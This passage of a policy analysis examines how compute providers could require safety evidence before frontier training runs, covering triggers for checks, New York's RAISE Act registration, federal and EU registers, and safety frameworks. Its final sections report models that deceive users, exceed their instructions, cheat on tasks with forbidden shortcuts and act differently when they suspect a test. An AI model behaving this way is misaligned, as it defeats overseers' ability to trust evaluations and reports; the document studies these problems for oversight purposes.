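A provider could ask for proof when the developer signs a contract for computing capacity, when the provider hands over a cluster above a set size, or when the developer declares that a run is starting.

When a contract is signed, the provider knows who the customer is and how much capacity it wants, and the customer does not yet depend on the chips. A check then would cover almost every developer that rents on a large scale, but also companies that only serve finished models. The provider can tell little about training from capacity. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI had enough chips at the end of 2025 to perform 10^26 FLOP in less than two days at 40% of their peak speed. Nearly any contract with a leading developer would exceed the threshold many times over. Evidence collected at signing could also be years old by the time a run began.

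Nvidia reportedly requires smaller cloud companies to list their customers, and the capacity each one needs, before it allocates chips to them (Faisal 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, citing The Information). Nvidia has not published the requirement. Such a list would identify the large customers but would not show which of them train models and which only run them.

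Checking when the provider hands over a cluster depends less on the customer's honesty. The provider can see that it is connecting 11,000 or more chips for one customer, so it could question a developer that hadn't disclosed a planned run. But the size threshold has to be low enough to cover large runs. SB 1047 would have applied to clusters with a capacity of about 100,000 H100s, so it would have missed a site with 32,000, even though such a site could pass 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

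A lower limit causes more false alarms. Because final training runs use only a small part of a developer's compute, many large clusters would trigger the check without hosting a covered run. The check could also come at the wrong time. Epoch AI describes an Anthropic deal in which the chips arrive in about 16 stages over a little more than a year. Each delivery could trigger a check, but once the chips were in place, Anthropic could start one run after another without a new allocation to trigger another.

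The United States already uses a test of this kind for a different purpose. Under an interim final rule in force since November 19, 2026, a company needs a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the site will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule says it is meant to stop customers from using remote access to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

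Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the limit. At 40% of their peak speed, they would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 FLOP. A limit this low is workable because the rule applies only to customers based in certain countries, and a provider can usually find out where a company has its headquarters. A condition that applied the same limit to all customers would cover many routine jobs.

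Two parts of the export rule would be useful in a safety condition. The rule counts data centers together if they share resources and balance work between them, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading one customer over several buildings. It also covers chips that went to a site for a permitted purpose and later begin serving a restricted customer. A safety condition could similarly cover a cluster that a developer rented to serve users and then switched to training.

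A declaration by the developer is the most precise trigger, because only the developer knows when a run begins and how large it is meant to be. The provider could ask for evidence about a specific model and would get few false alarms, mostly from runs the developer later abandoned. The law published by the New York State Senate fits this approach because its definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has begun training a model and intends to use enough computing to pass the threshold of 10^26 operations. Its duties can therefore apply before a run reaches that size.

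A developer that wants to avoid the check can choose not to declare the run. Even an honest developer may be unsure what to declare, because it may extend a run that is going well, or return months later to a saved copy of the model and continue training. A run planned at 8 × 10^25 FLOP could then pass 10^26 in its last weeks, when stopping it would waste the most money. The provider could reduce this problem by requiring notice of any run expected to exceed 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and asking for the full evidence only if the plan or the actual use approached 10^26.

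The declaration works better when combined with the other two checks. The contract can require the declaration, and the provider can ask what any cluster above about 11,000 H100 equivalents is for. A customer that only serves models could answer in a sentence, so a false alarm at that stage is easy to resolve. The provider can also compare the answer with usage records later.

### Developers outside the condition

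All of this assumes that the developer is a customer of a compute provider. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 suggest that this is true for about half of the computing used by five leading American developers. The table combines Epoch AI's usage figures with the suppliers named in its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

| Developer | Compute in use, in H100 equivalents (90% range) | Main source |
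|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) | Google, its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) | Rented from Google and Amazon |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million) | Meta, its parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70 million) | SpaceX, its parent company |

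The central estimates for the three developers inside larger companies add up to about 52% of the total. The division between developers that own their compute and those that rent it has since shifted a little. SpaceX now rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, and Meta has signed deals to rent from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A condition in rental contracts would cover nearly everything OpenAI and Anthropic train, but it would cover the other three developers only when they rented from another company.

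This would be unfair as well as incomplete. Google could demand safety evidence from Anthropic while training its own Gemini models without providing any. It would also give OpenAI and Anthropic another reason to buy their own chips, which both are reportedly interested in doing.

The usual remedy is to apply the rule to internal compute, as Heim and colleagues propose. The company would have to treat its AI laboratory as a customer, record which chips it uses and produce the same evidence before a large run. Outsiders cannot do this accounting. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that its estimates have to exclude capacity that a parent company rents to others, and the upper end of its range for Google DeepMind is about 2.5 times the lower end. Even with better records, the company would be checking itself, so it would have to send its evidence to an outside body, such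 as a regulator or an auditor. Only a law could compel it to do so. These requirements would take extra staff and expose internal plans, but they would put the same burden on developers that own chips as on those that rent them.

### Leases with several owners

Some arrangements fall between renting and owning. Anthropic has a five-year lease on more than a gigawatt of Google's chips with AI XPV Platform, a company that investors set up for this one deal. Anthropic rents space for computing equipment from Fluidstack, which leases it from the owners of five sites. At one of them, Lake Mariner in New York, the developer TeraWulf sponsors the companies that own the buildings. Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

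Heim and colleagues focus on companies that "own and operate data centers". Here, different companies own the chips, own the building and operate the machines. A rule for the chips' owner would apply to a financing vehicle, which has no obvious way to check a safety framework. Fluidstack supplies operating services at the site, so it is better placed to notice how the machines are used and to interrupt a run. A rule could therefore assign the duty to whichever company operates the machines and require the owners to allow for it in their leases. Lenders would probably charge more as a result.

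### Runs split between providers or countries

Splitting a run between distant sites that work at the same time is hard because the chips constantly exchange data, but splitting it into stages is much easier. A developer could train for two months at one provider, then copy the saved model to another and continue there. The sites don't need a fast link between them, and each provider might supply only 6 × 10^25 FLOP of a 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP run.

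Providers could detect a training run split across them by sharing records, but only if they knew which jobs belonged to the same model. Usage totals alone would not show this, since a large developer has many jobs at several providers at any time. The developer would have to give each model an identifier and use it with every provider. Sharing those records would let rivals learn when the developer was training and on what scale. A regulator or another neutral body could avoid this by collecting the totals and telling a provider only whether a model had passed the threshold.

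A cheaper option is for the provider to require a signed statement of how much computing an existing model has already used elsewhere before a developer continues training it. The provider could not verify the figure without records from the company that supplied the earlier computing. But a false figure would at least be a breach of contract, and investigators could later check it against bills from both companies.

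Moving the run abroad evades a provider's condition more completely, because the condition applies only to that provider's machines. Laws on developers can reach further. New York's, for example, covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, so it still applies to a company that trains overseas and then sells to New Yorkers. But it has little effect on a model that the developer keeps for its own use in another country.

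The export rule shows another way to reach foreign sites. It applies to American-controlled chips in data centers anywhere and, as Morrison Foerster notes, makes no exception for products that contain only a small share of American technology. Congress could in principle attach a safety condition to the same chips. Foreign governments might object to American supervision of lawful work in their territory, and their companies would have more reason to buy chips from other suppliers. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI chips by computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A training run on Chinese-made chips at a Chinese company's own site would face a safety condition only if China adopted one.

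## Checking a developer's registration with a regulator

Registration is the easiest evidence for a provider to check. A public authority keeps the record, so the provider does not have to rely on the developer's word, and someone with no knowledge of AI can look up a name. New York's register of large AI developers takes effect on January 1, 2027, and two bills in Congress would create federal registers.

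Heim and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a provider release chips only after seeing proof that the developer had notified the government of the run. New York's register comes close to supplying that proof, but it records companies rather than individual runs, and each company files one statement covering everything it trains.

### New York's disclosure statement

*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, the registration section of the RAISE Act, forbids a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the scheme's running costs. A developer counts as large if it meets both of New York's thresholds, 10^26 FLOP for the model and $500 million in revenue for the previous calendar year.

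The statement has to give:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its main place of business and of each office in New York;
- its larger owners;
- three contact people, the first of whom answers inquiries from government.

A privately held developer must name everyone who owns, or in the past five years has owned, at least 5% of it, but a publicly traded one must name only owners of 50% or more. Few large public companies have an owner of that size, so this part of their statements will often be blank. A developer that goes public will therefore tell the office less about its owners than it did before.

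The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if a frontier model changes hands or the information in the statement changes materially. The office that receives the statements must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. The law does not specify whether the list will also show owners or filing dates.

That office is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services. It opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The office is new and small. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reported the appointment of DIGIT's first full-time employee in September, and said that more would follow and that existing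 department staff were already working on the law.

The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, plus whatever the developer owes toward the office's costs. Over a 90-day run, the daily fines would total $90,000, less than 0.1% of the $139 million cost of a 10^26 FLOP run. The state attorney general can also seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law firm Wiley reads these penalties as covering a missing disclosure statement too (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Even $3 million would pay for only about two days of chips for such a run. A provider could put far more pressure on the developer than the fines do by withholding chips until it registers.

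### How a provider would make the check

The check has four steps:

1. Establish which company will train the model. The customer that signed the contract may be a reseller or a subsidiary, while a parent company files with the state.
2. Look up that company on the office's list and keep a dated copy of the page.
3. Ask the developer for a copy of its statement and for the office's confirmation of receipt. Compare the names, addresses and owners with what the provider already knows from billing and its own identity checks.
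4. Write down the filing date, and require the developer to report any renewal or change.

The last two steps are necessary because the law requires each developer to have a current statement, but the office only has to list developers that have filed one, so a company whose statement has lapsed might stay on the list. The developer's copy is weaker evidence than the list because it comes from the developer, but it shows the filing date, and the provider can compare it with other records.

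A match proves that the developer has identified itself to the state and that officials have a contact there. If the copy of the statement is genuine, the provider also learns who owns a private developer, which can help with other duties, such as checking whether a customer falls under the export rules for companies based in China.

A listing does not prove anything about safety. Section 1428 does not require a developer to submit a safety framework or test results, or require the office to investigate the developer before listing it. False information can bring the same daily fine as a missing statement, but only if someone notices it. The RAISE Act separately requires these companies to publish a safety framework and to send the office regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, but a developer could be late with both and still appear on the list.

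A provider also cannot use a listing to learn about the training run it is about to host. A developer that files in January 2027 and has no material changes to report does not have to renew until January 2029, and could train several generations of models before then.

According to the text published by the New York State Senate, the office may adopt rules to carry out the act and may consider requiring developers to send it their safety frameworks. If the office required this and added the date of each framework to its list, a provider could check for both documents in one search.

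Even the bare list gives a provider a reason to ask about registration. Section 1428 relies on companies to register themselves, and a small office may not hear about a new developer for months. A provider connecting 30,000 chips for a customer already knows that the customer exists. Asking would alert developers that had overlooked the law, and the provider wouldn't have to pass any information to the state.

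### Registers in federal bills and European law

Two of the four schemes below register developers, and two register models.

| | New York, section 1428 | FRONTIER Act | S.5061 | EU AI Act, Article 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Enacted, in force from January 1, 2027 | Proposed | Proposed | In force |
| Subject of the entry | Developer | Developer | Model | Model |
| Deadline | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model | The same, with 90 days' grace for newly qualifying developers | Before release | Two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the developer knows that it will |
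| Regular renewal | Every two years | Every year | None | None |
| List | Public list of filers | Public list of filers | Registry of publicly available models | Commission must publish a list of models |
| Daily fine for not registering | $1,000 | $10,000 | None specific to registration | None in Article 52 |

The registration clause in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (FRONTIER Act, 2026) closely follows New York's, including the 5% and 50% ownership rules and the three contacts. Developers would file with a Commerce Department official. Annual renewal would give a provider more current information. The clause would also apply nationwide, so no one would need to determine whether any part of a training run in Texas took place in New York.

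The bill's fine of $10,000 a day would total $900,000 over a 90-day run, less than 1% of the cost of a run at 10^26 FLOP. The same section also contains a general penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, but does not make clear whether a prosecutor could seek that amount for a missing registration. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to two committees on July 23, 2026.

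U.S. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S.5061) would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology set up a registry of publicly available frontier models. Developers would register each model before introducing it into commerce. A model that does not exist yet would have no entry, so before a training run the compute provider could look up only the developer's earlier models. The provider might not have access even to those entries, because the bill does not expressly open the registry to outsiders, although King & Spalding describe the registry as public.

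S.5061 also provides for a developer to attest, through the registry, that it submitted its model to a testing facility run by the National Security Agency. This entry would be the developer's own statement, stored in a government database, but a provider could easily mistake it for the agency's confirmation. The bill's fine of at least $100,000 a day is for failing to give the agency access to a model before release, not for failing to register.

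In July, King & Spalding thought S.5061 was unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ended. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

European law comes closest to requiring notice of a particular run. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the computation threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. The notice must include the information needed to show this. A developer planning a run of 10^26 FLOP knows before it starts that the model will pass the European threshold of 10^25, so its two weeks begin before the run does. If the developer counted the two weeks only from when the model reached the threshold, nine days into a 90-day run, it could notify the Commission as late as day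 23.

A provider serving a developer covered by the EU rules could therefore ask for a copy of the notice and proof that the Commission received it. If the developer had settled its plans less than two weeks earlier, the law would not yet require the notice, but the developer would lose little by sending it early.

A developer can notify the Commission and still argue that its model, despite its size, poses no systemic risk. The Commission then decides whether to accept the argument. It can also designate models as posing systemic risk when nobody has notified it.

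Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets and confidential business information. The article sets no date for the first list, and a developer might well regard an unannounced model as confidential. A contract should therefore accept proof of the developer's notice to the Commission, and treat an entry on the list as useful but not essential.

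### Federal testing without a public record

The federal government also tests some models before release, but a provider cannot look up the results. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, directs agencies to set up a voluntary framework for this testing. A developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model" and can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that agencies use a classified process to assess models' ability to carry out and defend against cyberattacks and to set the threshold for coverage. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet the threshold, and confidentiality protections apply to the access developers give.

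A developer could tell a provider that it had taken part, and might produce correspondence to support this, but the provider would have no public record to check it against. The provider also could not hold a refusal against a developer, since the order disclaims any mandatory licensing or permit. Even senators have had trouble finding out how the government reviews models. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, describes a letter in which five senators called the standards for judging a model's national security risk opaque. These tests take place shortly before release, so before a new run they could only provide information about the developer's previous models.

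### Newcomers who may lawfully be missing

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are all well above New York's revenue threshold and have strong reasons to register, so checking their registration will seldom reveal anything. The check would be more informative for a company about to train its first very large model, but such a company may lawfully be unregistered.

One reason is that a developer's revenue can bring it under the law during a run. Suppose a start-up has revenue of $300 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027, and begins a 120-day run above the threshold on October 1, 2027. New York's test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so the start-up is not a large developer when the run begins but becomes one on January 1, 2028, when the run is about three-quarters complete. Section 1428 has no grace period, so the start-up needs a statement on file that day. A provider that checked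 the register only at the start of the run would have found no entry, accepted the start-up's explanation and never learned whether it registered.

A rich company can also have no statement on file because it has not yet started training a frontier model. New York's definition of a frontier developer begins to apply when training starts, so a carmaker with revenue of $50 billion that has never trained such a model falls outside it while negotiating for chips. A provider that checks when the contract is signed will find no statement, because none is required yet. Once the run starts, the carmaker may not develop the model in New York without one, so the provider would do better to check again on the day it hands over the chips, and to release them only if the carmaker has filed.

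Even that moment is somewhat uncertain, because the act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A developer could argue that no frontier model exists, and so it has nothing to register for, until the run passes that total. But the definition of a frontier developer includes those who only intend to pass the threshold, which supports the opposite reading. DIGIT could settle the question by rule.

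The FRONTIER Act would widen this gap by giving a developer 90 days to register after it first qualified as large. If the carmaker qualified on March 1, the day it began its first run, it would not have to register until May 30 and could complete a 90-day run before then. The grace period makes sense for a company with paperwork to prepare, but it means a provider could not treat a developer's absence from the federal list as evidence of a violation.

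In New York, location could also explain a missing registration. A company that trains in Texas, has no staff working on the model in New York and has not yet released anything there may not have to file until it does. The act exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium, and academic research at the state's universities.

### What to do with each result

A provider could handle the possible results as follows:

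- If the developer is on the list, the provider confirms that the statement is current and belongs to the right company, saves the record and moves on to the other evidence. It should not relax any other condition because of the listing.
- If the developer is not on the list and says that it is exempt, the provider asks for a signed statement of the reason. For the revenue test, it can ask for audited accounts covering the developer and its affiliates. For a first run, it can ask the developer to file by the day training begins. The contract should require the developer to report any change that ends the exemption, and the provider should look again each January, when a new year's revenue starts to count.
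- If the developer is not on the list and has no exemption, the provider holds back the chips until it files. The form asks only for names, addresses, owners and contacts, so an honest developer should be able to complete it quickly.

Some cases will be unclear, for example when a company disputes whether it develops its model partly in New York. The provider could ask the developer to get a written answer from DIGIT rather than decide the legal question itself. If DIGIT did not answer in time, the provider could accept a voluntary filing, provided that DIGIT took filings from companies that did not have to make them.

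An exempt developer may be more of a concern than a registered one, since it may have little experience with severe risks and fewer duties under the law. The provider should apply its other conditions, such as requiring a safety framework or a security certificate, to both, because otherwise exempt newcomers would face the least scrutiny.

### China's rule for websites

Since 2005, China has required hosting companies to check that websites are registered. Under the information ministry's filing rules for non-commercial sites, anyone who runs a site on a server in mainland China must file with the authorities, and a hosting company may not connect a site whose owner has not filed. The hosting company usually collects the owner's identity documents and submits the filing. The provincial regulator then issues a number, which the owner displays on the home page and anyone can look up in a public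 database. Large hosts such as Alibaba Cloud do not let a domain name point to a mainland server until the domain has a number.

The arrangement can work on a very large scale because the host only has to make a simple check. It has been less successful at producing accurate filings. In 2010, after five years of mandatory filing, the ministry ordered hosting companies to verify website owners' identities in person and photograph them, evidently because filings were still unreliable. Website owners can also avoid the rule by renting a server in Hong Kong, where it does not apply.

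A compute provider would have an easier job in some respects. Only a handful of its customers are capable of a frontier run, and it knows them well, so a developer is unlikely to deceive it with a false name. Moving a workload that needs tens of thousands of chips abroad is also much harder than moving a website, though a developer with enough money and time could do it.

The Chinese system also works as a form of permission. The authorities can cancel a site's filing, and the host must then disconnect the site, which makes the system useful for censorship. Section 1428 does not expressly give DIGIT the power to refuse or cancel a developer's statement. If a later law added that power, any provider that required registration for service would be enforcing the office's refusals.

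## What a developer can state before the model exists

Before training, a developer has only a plan, some smaller experiments and its experience with earlier models. It can therefore sign only three kinds of statement: facts about the present, forecasts about the run and its result, and promises about its own conduct.

### Facts, forecasts and promises

Before training starts, a developer can state that it has published a safety framework, that a named person is responsible for the safety of the run, and that it tested whether its previous model could help with biological weapons. Each statement is true or false on the day the developer signs it, so a single contrary record can refute it. Anyone can look for the framework on the developer's website, but the test records are on the developer's own computers.

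"This run will use about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP" and "the model will not be able to plan an attack on a power grid" are forecasts. Nobody can refute them until the run has finished, and even then only if the developer was specific. Anthropic's stock-market filing contained a vaguer forecast. *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in early November 2026 the company warned investors that it "may imminently meet" its own safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress. Because the warning gave no date or probability, it could hardly turn out wrong.

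On November 10, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. A developer's forecast can therefore trigger the developer's own safety rules, but an outsider cannot check what a company expects. An evaluator with inside access is better able to check such claims. METR, a nonprofit that had seen internal data, concluded in the same month that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

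An honest and careful developer can still make a wrong forecast, so a single miss proves little, and a long record is more useful. Suppose a developer forecasts ten results as ranges and says it is 90% confident in each. If that confidence is justified and the forecasts are independent, the chance that five or fewer ranges contain the true value is about one in 600, so a developer with such a record was almost certainly overconfident. In practice, forecasts about one model tend to be wrong together, so the provider would need results from several runs.

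Before training starts, a developer can promise to test the model halfway through and stop if it passes the developer's threshold for cyberattacks. The developer breaks this promise only if it fails to test or stop when required. To make a breach visible, the promise has to specify a trigger, an action, a deadline and someone outside the team who receives the result. A promise that the developer "may consider" pausing cannot be broken, because it commits the developer to nothing. Even a precise promise does not show whether the developer will keep it.

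Developers often mix these kinds of claims in one sentence. "We train all our models responsibly under our published framework" combines a factual claim that the framework is published, an implied promise to follow it, and a claim to train "responsibly", which nobody can check. A provider should ask developers to list each claim separately.

### What a safety framework has to contain

A provider can confirm that a safety framework exists, but the contents are mostly promises. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies committed to publishing these frameworks. By the time Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed the frameworks in detail in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), twelve of these companies had published one and six, including Mistral AI and MiniMax, had not.

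In California, SB 53 already makes publication a legal duty for large developers. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects:

- its use of national and international standards and industry best practice;
- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk;
- the safeguards it applies after that assessment;
- its review of the assessment and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
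- its use of outside assessors;
- when and how it updates the framework;
- the security of unreleased models;
- its response to serious safety incidents;
- internal management to ensure that staff follow these processes;
- risks from its own use of its models, including a model that evades oversight.

Under the law, the company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. A developer that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. That uncertainty gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because they are less likely to violate a loosely worded one. New York's RAISE Act will require a similar document from January 2027.

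Developers can sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. A signatory divides each severe risk into tiers, states which safeguards it will apply at each tier, and names points in a model's life at which it will run extra tests. It also gives its best estimate of when one of its models will exceed the highest tier any of them has reached so far, and states the assumptions behind that estimate.

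That estimate is close to what a compute provider would want before a run, because the developer makes it before the model exists. But signatories send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office and do not have to publish them in full, so the provider would need a copy from the developer and proof that the AI Office had received the same text.

### How good the frameworks are

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored each of the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scale ran from 0% (the framework does not mention the subject) to 100% (it could hardly be better). One researcher first scored each part, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "as appropriate".

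The criteria fall into four groups, which count equally toward the total. The last column below gives the score of an imaginary framework that copied the best existing passage on every criterion.

| Group of criteria | Highest score | Median | Best passages combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 32% (OpenAI) | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing risks and setting limits | 28% (OpenAI) | 17% | 39% |
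| Reducing risks | 41% (Anthropic) | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% (Anthropic) | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% (Anthropic) | 18% | 54% |

Cohere had the lowest overall score, at 8%. No company scored 25% or more for defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words like "severe" without saying how they would measure severity. None committed to a process for finding kinds of risk it had not already listed. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero.

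These percentages are low partly because the criteria are demanding. Airlines and nuclear operators developed their practices over decades, and the assessment describes its criteria as aspirational. The ranking also depends on the method. The assessment gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while the website AI Lab Watch, which also considers research and other conduct, gave them 5% and 20%. Anthropic's score is out of date because the company replaced its framework in February 2026. The assessment is more useful to a provider as a list of passages to look for than as a source of pass marks, because requiring a minimum score would mean judging companies on how they write.

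Stelling and colleagues also warn that they read documents and did not inspect practice. A careful company with a short framework may score worse than a careless one with a detailed framework. xAI (now SpaceXAI) had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, where developers usually report them. An earlier draft of its framework had set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks, and the final version, published the month after the model's release, omitted the thresholds.

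### What a provider could check in a framework

A provider's contracts staff, with no training in AI safety, could do the following in a day or so:

1. Find the framework on the developer's own website and save a dated copy.
2. Check that it names the company that will train the model, and that it applies to models still in training as well as released ones.
3. Look for each of California's ten subjects and note any that are missing.
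4. Compare the text with the previous version and ask the developer to explain anything it has removed or softened.

Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear reason, so it is worth having the provider save a copy of the developer's commitments at the start of every run. The developer then cannot quietly change them halfway through.

None of these steps would show whether the framework is adequate. A start-up could pass all four by copying a leading developer's framework and changing the name. Judging a threshold for biological weapons, for example, requires knowing what an amateur could already do without the model and how well the proposed test measures what the model adds. A provider with its own AI laboratory may employ people with this knowledge, but they work for the developer's competitor.

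The provider also could not tell whether staff follow the framework. If the framework calls for tests every three months, the evidence that they took place is in the developer's internal records, which an outside assessor would have to see. California's SB 53 does not require a start-up below its revenue threshold to publish a framework, so the provider might have to require one.

### Test results from earlier models

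An earlier model's test results set a rough minimum for the next model's abilities. A larger model trained with better methods will usually do at least as well as the last one, so if the last model could help an amateur produce a dangerous virus, the provider should assume the next one can too and ask which safeguards are ready. The provider can learn much less from a reassuring result, because the developer is paying for a new run to get abilities that the last model lacked.

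A model's behavior, such as how often it deceives users or exceeds its instructions, may get better or worse from one model to the next. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on September 28 that it would not. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, cites Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model showed high levels of deception. It was also willing to exceed its instructions without checking back. According to Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorized task and one of reporting its actions.

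If a compute provider had asked for test results before this training began, OpenAI could truthfully have sent the predecessor's better scores, and the provider would have had no reason to object. OpenAI found the problem by testing the new model. The version number suggests that the model was an update to an existing one. If so, a fairly small amount of new training was enough to make the behavior worse.

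OpenAI also made the decision alone. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits the company for it and for recent pauses in the development of other models, but argues that a private company should not be the one to decide. A provider could not have settled the matter before the run either, but it could have obtained a promise that OpenAI would test the finished model and send the results to someone outside the company.

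Developers' own safety procedures show the same limit. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists three methods: fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which testers try to provoke bad behavior. All three require an existing model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* arranges the company's safeguards by stage and places alignment tests at the point where staff start to use a model internally. For the earlier research stage, it describes sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can reach.

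Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) uses experience with earlier models as evidence that severe hidden misalignment (a model secretly pursuing harmful aims) is unlikely in the models it covers. But this is one of four supports for the claim, and another is an assessment of the covered models themselves, which a developer cannot do before training. The report also lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. This limitation matters most for a very large new run.

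### Models that suspect a test

Even good test results for the previous model may not describe how it behaves in ordinary use, because recent models often suspect they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, examined a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one alignment test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated.

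The 96% does not measure how far the results are off, because a model can consider the possibility that it is being tested and then act as it would have anyway. Anthropic has published a closer measure. Its researchers used tools that read a model's internal activity and found that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The post criticizes Anthropic for not estimating whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

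An experiment with two Claude models suggests that the effect can be large and can appear suddenly from one version to the next. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave each model a task with a forbidden shortcut and counted how often it cheated. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. A prediction for Fable 5.2 based on the Fable 5.1 result would have been badly wrong. The work took a couple of days and covers one task, and peralice presents it as tentative.

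A model that suspects it is being tested may look less safe than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real use, where agents met warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did change its performance, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. A model that guesses the purpose wrongly may therefore fail a test even though it would behave safely in real use.

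A provider could ask the developer to state which version of the model it tested, whether the list of tests is complete, and how often the model appeared to suspect it was being tested. The provider could then compare the answers with the published model card. But without direct access to the developer's code and data, it could not confirm that the developer had reported all the bad results.

### Forecasting from smaller runs

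A developer can also train a series of small models in the same way as the planned large one, measure them, and extend the trend. This works well for prediction error. The usual formula is:

L(C) = a × C^b + c

Here L is the error on text the model has not seen, and C is the training computation. The developer fits a, b and c to the small runs. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as computation grows, and c is the error that no amount of computation removes.

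Suppose b is −0.05. A run 10,000 times larger then multiplies the first term by 10,000^−0.05, or about 0.63. If the true exponent is −0.06, the multiplier is about 0.58, so this fairly large error in the exponent changes the forecast of the first term by less than 10%.

According to OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the company accurately predicted the model's final error shortly after the training run started, based on models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computation. It also predicted how many problems GPT-4 would solve on part of a programming test, based on models trained with at most a thousandth.

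An experiment one-thousandth the size of a $139 million training run costs about $139,000, so a provider could reasonably expect a developer to have done such experiments.

Practical abilities are harder to forecast, partly because many tasks require a long series of correct steps. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a 20-step task about 1% of the time. At 90% per step, it completes the task 12% of the time, and at 98%, 67%. If only completed tasks are counted, gradual improvement at each step looks like almost no progress followed by a sharp rise. Small models may also score zero on the dangerous tasks that matter most, which leaves no trend to extend.

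In 2025, Lourie, Hu and Cho reviewed existing data on how scores on particular tasks change with scale. They found a predictable trend in only 39% of cases, and small changes in the experimental setup could alter the pattern completely. The GPT-4 report describes one reasoning task on which larger models had been doing worse, but GPT-4 did well.

Small runs that imitate only the initial training also do not show what a model gains from reinforcement learning and other later work. No formula like the one above exists for tendencies such as deception. OpenAI had a release date for GPT-6.1 Astra but changed its mind because of its tests on the finished model, so it presumably had not expected the result.

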